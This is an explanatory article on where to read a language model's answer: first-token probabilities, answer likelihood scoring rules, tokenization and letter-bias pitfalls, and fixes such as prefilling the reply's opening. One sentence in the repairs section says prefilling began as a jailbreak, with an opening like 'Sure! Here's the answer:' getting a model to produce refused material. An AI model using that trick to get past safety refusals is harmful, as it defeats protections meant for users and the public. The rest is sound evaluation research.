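# Where to read a language model's answer: the next token, answer likelihoods, whole continuations and hidden layers

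## How a model produces an answer, and why prediction and knowledge can differ

A language model is a computer system that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude repeat this prediction, adding one piece at a time until the reply is complete. Researchers question these systems to find out what they have learned and whether their replies are honest. They can measure the reply, the probabilities behind it, and the numbers inside the network that produced those probabilities, but these measurements do not always give the same answer. A readout is a rule that turns one of these measurements into "the model's answer", and the choice of readout can determine whether a model passes a test.

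### From text to probabilities

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most common words are single tokens. Tokenizers split words in other languages more finely. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model replaces each token with its index number in a fixed vocabulary, then replaces that number with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers learned in training.

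These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, and for every token position, the model holds one vector, called the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a running sum: a layer adds to the hidden state and leaves the earlier contributions in the total. Two components do the adding. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and often supplies stored facts. With $h_0$ as the starting vector, and leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is

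$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

The hidden state halfway through the model's layers already contains everything the earlier layers have added, so researchers look there for an answer the model has not finished computing.

After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$,

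$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the softmax gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change them, and the gap of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" about 1.35 times as probable as "the", whatever the other logits are.

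A decoding method then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. A temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, and at 0.1 it rises to .95. The same model can therefore write different text depending on the decoding method and temperature. The chosen token joins the context and the calculation runs again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

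The probability of a longer string follows from the probabilities of its tokens. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$, the product rule is

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

In the textbook example, "all" has probability .44 and "the" has probability .77 after "all", so the string "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, because products of many small numbers are awkward to handle. The log-probability of "all the" is −0.82 plus −0.26, or −1.08.

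Each factor is at most 1, so a string's probability can't rise as the string gets longer. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a million. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a string with probability $P$ takes on the order of $1/P$ samples to appear even once. Someone who has only the model's text therefore can't recover a long string's probability by sampling, although the model's own probabilities give it directly.

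The most probable answer may not start with the most probable first token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked about some habit gives "It" a probability of .5 as the first token and "Nothing" a probability of .4. "Causes arthritis" follows "It" with probability .6, and "happens" follows "Nothing" with probability .9. Greedy decoding starts with "It" and produces "It causes arthritis", which has a total probability of .30, even though "Nothing happens" has .36. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this kind of locally sensible choice as one reason to doubt that a single written answer reveals what a model does or does not know.

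### Base models and chat models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, have it predict each token from the ones before, and adjust its weights (the trainable numbers in the network) to make the token that really came next more probable. The penalty at each position is the negative log-probability of that token, which is about 0.82 if the model gave it a probability of .44 and about 2.5 if the model gave it .08. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training adjusts the weights in the same way for a false sentence as for a true one.

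A model still learns facts, because it needs them to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Continuing that document well requires long multiplication. But predicting human writing well also requires learning what people get wrong, and the model learns both from the same training.

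Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Whether the continuation is an answer depends on what sort of document the prompt resembles. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which the model wrote a plausible continuation of the text but didn't do what the prompt asked. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote another request of the same kind, about the theory of gravity. Told to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English, writing that the dog crossed the road.

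A chat model is a base model that has had further training. In instruction tuning, developers train it on many instructions paired with suitable responses, and the penalty now counts only the tokens of the response. In preference alignment, they show it pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected by a human or another model, and shift its probabilities towards the chosen one. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Correctness directly affects the weights in that last stage, but in preference alignment it affects them only to the extent that the judges reward it, which they do not always do. For example, in one of the textbook's pairs, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected reply is "Yes", and the chosen one falsely claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies.

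Base models and chat models differ less than their names suggest. Marks and colleagues note that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI. In 2021, one group did this by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Marks and colleagues argue that a chat model still predicts text, specifically the speech of one character, the Assistant, whose traits the extra training has refined. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, a chat model's reply is also a prediction, and its truthfulness depends on what sort of character the training has produced.

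### One sentence about knuckles

Given the prompt "Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes", a good predictor should put a high probability on "arthritis". The belief is so common that Arthritis UK's *Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?* (2025) treats it as something everyone has heard. The completed sentence is true as a statement about what people believe.

The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis appears to be false. In *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis*, deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano (2011) surveyed 215 people aged 50 to 89 who had had an X-ray of the right hand. Of those with osteoarthritis, 18.0% cracked their knuckles, compared with 23.2% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither years of cracking nor years multiplied by daily frequency was associated with more arthritis in the joints they could test.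 They also summarise an earlier study of 300 people, which found hand osteoarthritis in 16% of crackers and 16% of everyone else. People who have had a hand X-ray are not a random sample, but neither study supports the claim.

The prompt could instead read "Radiographic studies of the hand have found that cracking your knuckles causes", which ends with the same four words. A model that has learned from some medical writing should now give less probability to "arthritis" and more to "no", as in "no increase in arthritis". Its weights are the same for both prompts. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes from it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an example where truth hardly matters. The phrase "Messi is greater than" suggests Maradona or Ronaldo, but after a discussion of the 2022 World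 Cup final it may well suggest Mbappé.

The answer "arthritis" to the first prompt is not good evidence of what the model has learned about joints. The answer "no" to the second is not much better evidence of medical knowledge, because a model could have learned that studies of folk beliefs tend to debunk them without learning anything about hands. Asking directly doesn't settle the matter either. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test set, includes the question of what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. A model that had never learned the medical finding would give that answer, but so would one that had learned it and was predicting the kind of answer people usually give.

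### Three meanings of "knowledge"

Part of the difficulty is that "the model knows this" can mean at least three different things, each with its own kind of evidence.

Knowledge can mean that the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For example, a model knows what happens when you crack your knuckles if it scores "nothing in particular happens" above "you get arthritis". Gekhman and colleagues formalize this as the share of right–wrong answer pairs that the model puts in the right order. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't depend on a single reply or wording. A model that knows where the Empire State Building stands should score both "NYC" and "New York City" above other cities. The result does depend on whether the scores are computed from the output probabilities or from the hidden states.

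Ranking also suits base models, whose generated text may not be an attempt to answer anything. Hongler and colleagues separate explicit knowledge, which one can get quickly and reliably by sampling answers, from implicit knowledge, which one can get by any procedure that uses the model's probabilities. They consider explicit knowledge ill-defined, or at best a poor guide, for a base model. Every model has these probabilities, and they do not depend on the decoding method. The wording of the prompt still affects a ranking, as the two knuckle prompts show.

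Knowledge can also mean that someone can decode the information from the model's hidden states. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "true" or "false", from those states. Probes have recovered many kinds of information, from syntactic categories to sentence length. But a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

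The most demanding meaning is that the model uses the information when it answers. To establish this, a researcher has to strengthen or suppress a pattern in the hidden states and see whether the answer changes, because observation alone is not enough. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding an internal pattern associated with sycophancy made the assistant's replies sycophantic. Such a result shows that the pattern can affect behaviour, but not that it is the only one that can. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusals. Even if one direction in the hidden states steers a model towards or away from refusing, other structures may do so too.

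A model can know the answer to a question in some of these senses and not in others. For example, its middle layers might encode the medical finding, and it might rank the right answer above "arthritis" when a tester offers both, but still write "arthritis" because the prompt reads like small talk.

### Four places to read an answer

The machinery offers four places to take a reading.

- Reading the next token takes in a prompt and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, of which the tester compares a few, such as "Yes" and "No".
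- Scoring offered answers takes in a prompt and a list of candidate strings, and returns a log-probability for each string.
- Reading a whole continuation takes in a prompt and a decoding rule, and returns text that a person or a program must then grade.
- Reading a middle layer takes in the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position, and returns what a decoder makes of it, either a list of favoured words or a probe's score.

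They also differ in the access they require. Anyone who can use a model can collect its text, but reading its hidden states requires the weights, so outside researchers can take middle-layer readings only from open-weight models.

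## Taking the first token as the answer

The simplest readout looks only at the first token of the reply, and testers mostly use it on multiple-choice questions. A tester writes out the question, labels the options A to D, and ends the prompt with "Answer:" or, for a chat model, with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The tester then runs the model once, keeps the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", ignores the rest, and takes the largest as the model's answer:

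$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{x \in \{A, B, C, D\}} P(x \mid \text{prompt})$$

The original scoring code for MMLU, a widely used test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, uses this first-token readout. In an example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the model's most probable next token is "Zygote", but the model still earns the point because the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

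The method became common because it leaves no text to interpret and takes only one pass through the network, while a written reply takes one pass per token. It also gives a degree of preference for each option. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, still chose it for these reasons for a system that picks which of three statements matches an image. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Look at the Text* that the method also suited base models such as GPT-3, whose written answers were hard to interpret.

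Testers need access to token probabilities, which many companies withhold. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) switched to using the letter the model generated because services such as Anthropic's interface for Claude 3 did not return probabilities. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, which in practice included the answer letters.

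This readout assumes that the reply begins with the answer. Solved examples in the prompt can get a model to reply that way. With five examples before each question, the base model LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% on MMLU when Hugging Face compared the probabilities of only the four answer letters. It scored 63.7% with a slightly different prompt and a stricter rule, which gave a point only if the model's next token was the right letter. Chat models often begin their replies with something other than the answer.

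### Replies that begin with something else

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first token and the written answer disagree. They tested six chat models on MMLU and on 414 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of public-opinion survey questions. They asked each question ten times, shuffling the options each time. For every reply they compared the most probable letter at the first position with the option that a trained classifier found in the full text. These are their MMLU results, with an instruction to give only a single letter:

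| Chat model | Mismatch | Accuracy by written answer | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The accuracy columns understate how often the readouts disagree. On Llama2-7b, the readouts gave different answers to more than half of the questions, but their accuracies differed by only 6.1 points. Two readouts can give different wrong answers, and the questions only one gets right can offset those only the other gets right. So similar accuracy is weak evidence that two readouts agree on a given question.

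Some mismatches came from conversational openings such as "Sure", and others from refusals. Llama2-7b refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed the subject on its written answers, but the first-token readout still assigned a letter to each question. On the opinion questions, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%.

Stricter instructions reduced the problem for most of the models but did not remove it, and a sample answer could make it worse. On Llama2-70b, the first-token readout was C 32.1% of the time when the prompt told the model to start with a letter, and about 85% of the time when the prompt showed the format with a dummy question and "Answer: C". The model's written answers to the dummy-question prompt were spread more evenly, so the sample answer mainly shifted the first-token probabilities.

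The first token can also mislead when it is a valid letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C". The readout records this answer as A, and the probability of "A" may be high because it is a common way to start an English sentence.

In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues tested which readout changes less when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They introduced typos, swapped words and reordered options, then computed the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and rises as its choices spread out. The text answer was more stable than the first token on models where the two often disagreed, but not where they mostly agreed. When the options were reordered, entropy on Llama2-7b was 1.04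 by first token and 0.68 by text. Gemma-7b had the highest mismatch between the two readouts, at 56.8%. Its entropy was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by text, and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text. Mistral-7b v0.2 had a mismatch of 10.2%, and its entropy was 0.52 by both readouts.

Because Llama 2 always began its reply with a space token and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:", they also tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the results slightly more stable, though still less stable than the written answers.

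### What newer models put first

Later models show the same problem, sometimes more severely. Cappelletti and colleagues found that on MMLU, the most probable first token in the whole vocabulary was a valid letter for 85.9% of questions with Qwen-2-7B, but for only 10.7% with Phi-4-14B and 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. Even so, comparing only the probabilities of the four letters gave Phi-4 an accuracy of 76.4% and Llama 63.1%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The letter probabilities can therefore contain information about the right answer even when the model is about to write something else. They are evidence of how the model ranks the options, but much weaker evidence of what it would tell a user.

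That information can also be missing, and the usual arithmetic doesn't show when it is. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note and a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers with only that note would answer correctly, and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. When allowed to write freely, the model produced "A" and then "50".

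A scorer that compares only the five numbers divides each one's probability by the total for all five, so even these tiny values become a normal-looking forecast. The forecasts' AUC, averaged over three Qwen3 models, was 0.493. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The prompt was unusually confusing because it contained two instructions, and deleting the first stopped the Qwen3 models from opening with a letter, but the scorer's output didn't reveal the problem.

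Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before dividing each one by the total. If the total is usually below 50%, the model will usually begin its answer with some other token. This was true of all nine models they tested on this prompt, including Qwen3-32B, whose median total was 0.4%.

The comparison can still be useful when the sum is low. Another test examined a software library that shows a model its own answer and takes the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. On the three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together had almost no probability. The probability of "True" alone ranked right answers no better than chance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with an AUC of 0.473. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.860. A tester can only find out whether a comparison with a low sum is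 useful by checking its scores against known answers.

When a question offers no answer options, the first token may have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma4-31B-it, a chat model, on school mathematics problems. The model put 99.5% of its first-token probability on a single token, while its base version spread the probability more widely. Forcing the chat model to start with other tokens from its top 20 left its accuracy nearly unchanged, so the 99.5% measures confidence about how to begin a solution. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) similarly notes that when models reason before answering, their first-token probabilities do not measure the probability of the final answer line.

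### One answer, several tokens

Even when the reply starts with the answer, the same letter can correspond to more than one token. Many vocabularies have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front (numbers 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1). The natural next token includes the space if the prompt ends with "Answer:", but is the bare letter if the tester has already typed the space.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two conventions on 15 models. Putting the space inside the letter token raised MMLU accuracy for every model, usually by less than three points. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 2.6 points to 0.5. The largest effect was a gain of more than 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings. The convention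 also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the spaced one.

An answer's probability can also be split between variants at the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "A" has a probability of .30 and "A" with a space has .05, while "B" has .25 and "B" with a space has .15. A tester who reads only the letters without a space picks A, but the totals are .35 for A and .40 for B. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's variants corrects this. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) did so for "red", "Red" and their spaced forms in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, and Pasa and colleagues did so for five spellings of "True". This method does not distinguish the answer "A" from the article "A", so it does not help with replies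 like "A possible answer could be C".

The opposite problem arises when different answers share a first token. "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" both begin with the token "Strongly" in the Qwen and Llama vocabularies. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) separates them by multiplying the probability of "Strongly" by the probability of the token that follows. Guo and colleagues show that a careless fix can create this problem. In a prompt for rating texts, adding a space before each of five scores raised their total probability on Qwen3-4B from about 1 in 80,000 to 99.4%. All of that probability belonged to the space token the scores shared, so the readout gave all five the same value.

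### Preferences for a letter or a position

Some models favour a particular letter regardless of which answer it labels. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested llama-30B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers split equally among the four letters. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on the original test was 53.1%. This rose to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, higher than GPT-3.5's accuracy under the same change, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

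Letter A normally labels the first option, so these results alone cannot distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two on GPT-3.5. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups. The bias was 5.5 points in the normal format and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could label any position. It dropped to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the option's text. Across the 20 models they tested, letters were usually the main cause of the bias, while position effects varied by model and task. For open-weight models, however, removing the letters meant comparing the probabilities of the options' full text, which usually lowered accuracy.

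The order of the options can affect a model's answer even when they aren't labelled with letters. Lovering and colleagues asked models to complete sentences about drawing a coloured marble from a bag. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first colour mentioned and Llama-3.1-8B the second, regardless of how many marbles of each colour there were.

Newer models have smaller biases on average, but the bias has not disappeared. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when every correct MMLU answer is placed at A, then at B, and so on. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the first two to 5.1 and 1.5 and left GPT-5.2 at 3.6. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with reasoning.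 These figures come from generated answers, so reading probabilities is not the only cause of the bias. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the experiment does not show whether the letter or the position caused the bias.

### Four scores from the same weights

A mismatch between the prompt format and the scored position can outweigh every other factor. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. A chat template is the layout of markers a chat model expects around each turn.

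| Prompt | How the scorer found the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Extracted the letter from the generated reply | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five examples | Extracted the letter from the generated reply | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five examples | Compared the choices' log-probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Compared letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

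The first three methods agree to within two points. The third also relies on probabilities, so using probabilities did not by itself cause the fourth's low score. In the fourth, the scorer looked for the letter at a position where the chat format did not reliably put it. Its score of 21.1% is slightly worse than guessing, and someone who saw only that number might conclude that the model knew nothing about the 57 subjects.

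The size of the effect depends on the model. Verma repeated the comparison between generated answers and first-position scoring, and found a gap of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B. The experiments didn't isolate the reason, but the models differ in their templates, letter tokens and later training, any of which could contribute. No fixed correction can therefore convert one kind of score into the other, and a scoring method that works on Mistral must be checked again on Qwen.

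### Repairs

The most direct fix is to write the opening words of the model's reply so that the next token has to be the answer. Cappelletti and colleagues started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then read the answer in the usual way. On MMLU, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a valid letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%, and its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Asking for a letter in the prompt was less reliable, and it lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%.

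Supplying the opening words of the reply addresses replies that start with a preamble and makes "A" less likely to be an article, but it does not always work. Phi-4's top token was still a valid letter on only 41.2% of questions. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick a number from a range, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave valid bare numbers a total probability below 1 in 10,000 even after the opening was supplied. Testers should recheck the options' total probability after adding an opening.

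A high total does not make the forecasts good, either. In Guo and colleagues' reader-forecasting task, the opening "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median total on Qwen3-4B from almost zero to 99.9%. The average AUC on the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.493 to 0.615, but the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

Supplying an opening also changes what the test measures. The technique began as an attack on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" leads a model to produce material it would otherwise refuse to give. In the test, a model that would have refused or reasoned first has to choose at once, so the result shows which option it favours when it must answer immediately.

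Averaging over option orders deals with letter and position preferences. The tester rotates the options so that each one appears once under each letter, runs the model on every version, and averages the probabilities that belong to the same option. With four options, the score for option $o$ is

$$\tilde{P}(o) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{k=1}^{4} P(\text{letter of } o \text{ in order } k \mid \text{prompt}_k)$$

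An extra preference for A now helps each option once. This takes four passes per question, while trying all 24 possible orders would take 24.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, PriDe, which estimates the letter preference and removes it. It treats the observed probability of a letter as proportional to a prior for that letter multiplied by the model's belief in the option it labels. To estimate the prior, the tester rotates the options on a small sample of questions and averages the log-probability of each letter over the four orders. Every option has appeared under every letter, so the effect of the content is the same for all four letters, and any remaining difference between them is the prior. For all other questions, the tester runs the model once and divides:

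$$P_{\text{corrected}}(o) \propto \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter of } o)}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter of } o)}$$

Suppose the model's prior probabilities for the letters A to D are .40, .30, .20 and .10, and its probabilities on one question are .42, .12, .36 and .10. The uncorrected answer is A. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.05, 0.40, 1.80 and 1.00, so the corrected answer is C. On a log scale, this subtracts a fixed amount from each letter's score. On yes-or-no questions, a similar shift of all scores towards one answer is called a threshold offset. If 5% of the questions are used to estimate the prior, the method needs an average of 1.15 passes per question. It relies on the model's preference among the letters being similar across questions, and Zheng and colleagues advise estimating the prior again when the subject matter changes.

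Averaging and PriDe both still score the first token, so neither can recover an answer that comes after "Sure". Wang and colleagues compared PriDe with written answers on the models whose first-token and written answers disagreed most often. On Llama2-7b and Gemma-7b, the written answers showed less letter bias than the corrected first-token scores, and on Gemma-7b they were still far more accurate.

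## Scoring each offered answer by its probability

A tester can measure how much probability a model gives to each offered answer in full, instead of reading the letter the model would write first. The tester places an answer after the question, runs the text through the network, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, without having the model write anything. This works for answers of any length and avoids mistaking the article "A" for a choice of option A. But if the model would open its reply with "Sure", every offered answer still gets a low probability.

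### What the model sees

Testers lay out the question in one of three ways. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a school science question about which material mainly makes up the Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

- Cloze scoring shows the model only the question and the word "Answer:". The tester scores the full text of each option as a continuation, and the model never sees the other three.
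- Lettered scoring shows all four options with letters and scores only the letters. This is the first-token readout applied to a multiple-choice question.
- Hybrid scoring, which Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, include in their comparison, lists the options without letters and scores their full text.

OpenAI's researchers introduced cloze scoring for GPT-3 in 2020 because the model did much better with it. The prompt resembles ordinary text, which suits a base model, and has no list of options whose order could bias the result. But the example question refers to "the following" materials, which a cloze prompt doesn't list, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense on its own. Lettered scoring handles both cases, but the model must also match its answer to the right letter. Hybrid scoring removes the letters but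 keeps the list, so the order of the options can still matter.

### Three rules that can pick three answers

In cloze and hybrid scoring, the tester also has to decide how to compare answers of different lengths. For an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens and a question $q$, three common rules are

$$\text{sum} = \log P(a \mid q)$$

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{n}$$

$$\text{PMI} = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a)$$

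PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. $P(a)$ is the probability of the same answer without the question, which testers usually measure after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". The difference therefore measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

The following invented example shows how much the choice can matter.

| Option | Tokens | Log-probability with the question (sum) | Log-probability without it | Mean per token | PMI |
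|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −8 | −14 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 1 | −5 | −6 | −5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −7 | −15 | −3.5 | 8 |

B has the highest sum, A the highest mean, and C the highest PMI. B is the most probable string, but it is also the shortest, and it is nearly as probable without the question. A has the most predictable tokens. The question makes C about 3,000 times as probable, compared with about 400 times for A and less than 3 times for B.

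Each rule corrects one bias and can introduce another. The sum of the token log-probabilities tends to favour short answers because every extra token lowers it. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), for example, describes a test in which "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three. It rejects the mean because averaging replaces the bias towards short options with a bias towards predictable ones. A long name with an improbable first token still gets a good mean if its later tokens are almost certain after the first. Many testers divide the sum by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, which makes the correction less dependent on how the tokenizer splits words.

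PMI has its own bias against answers that fit many questions. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that such answers have a high probability without any question, so PMI lowers their scores even when they are right. PMI also depends on the neutral prompt used to estimate $P(a)$. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found in *Surface Form Competition* that these estimates varied wildly without any context, so they measured $P(a)$ after a short phrase that fits the task, such as "because" for questions about causes.

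Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, mostly without solved examples in the prompt. PMI won or tied for first on between 62.5% and 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. Some of the exceptions were large. These are four of the results for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters:

| Test | Sum | Mean per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
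| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Changing the rule moves the score by about 24 points on both OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, in opposite directions. Holtzman and colleagues trace the exceptions to how people built the tests. HellaSwag's wrong endings came from GPT-2 and often sound odd even without the question, so the probability without the question is useful evidence, which PMI removes. Many of the right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which score well under the sum. Gu and colleagues later found much the same pattern on 15 newer base models. On all of them, PMI was the best rule for OpenBookQA and dividing by characters was the best for HellaSwag.

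A tester who tries every rule and reports the best score can gain many points without any change in the model. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, three scoring rules chose the same option only about 60% of the time. Its main results use PMI because that rule had been chosen in advance.

### Synonyms that are not on the list

Holtzman and colleagues favoured PMI as a remedy for what they call surface form competition. A model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different wordings of the same idea compete for it. In one of their examples, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model might give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score higher. In another example,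 GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that, when asked "Who barks?", gives "dog" a probability of .3, "puppy" .3 and "cat" .4. If the options are "dog" and "cat", the model gets the question wrong, even though it gave words for dogs a total probability of .6.

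To test whether this competition lowers scores in practice, Holtzman and colleagues flipped a set of cause-and-effect questions. In the original version, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". In the flipped version, it scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string is the same for both options, so its wording can't favour either. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less probable. In the flipped version, both wordings gave about −12.

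This shows that wording can affect the scores, but the accuracy results are weaker evidence that competition held the models back. Flipping the questions raised accuracy under the sum rule from 69.0% to 73.0% for the largest GPT-2 model but lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3 model. The flipped sentences may read less naturally, which could hide some of the benefit.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to limit how much damage competition could be doing. Let $M$ be the total probability of all the listed options. The most that synonyms can have taken is the remainder, $1 - M$. Synonyms therefore cannot have changed the model's choice if

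$$1 - M < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of .55 and "puddle" has .35. Even if the remaining .10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be .45, still below .55. In the barking example, .30 remains and "cat" leads by only .10, so the bound can't rule out competition.

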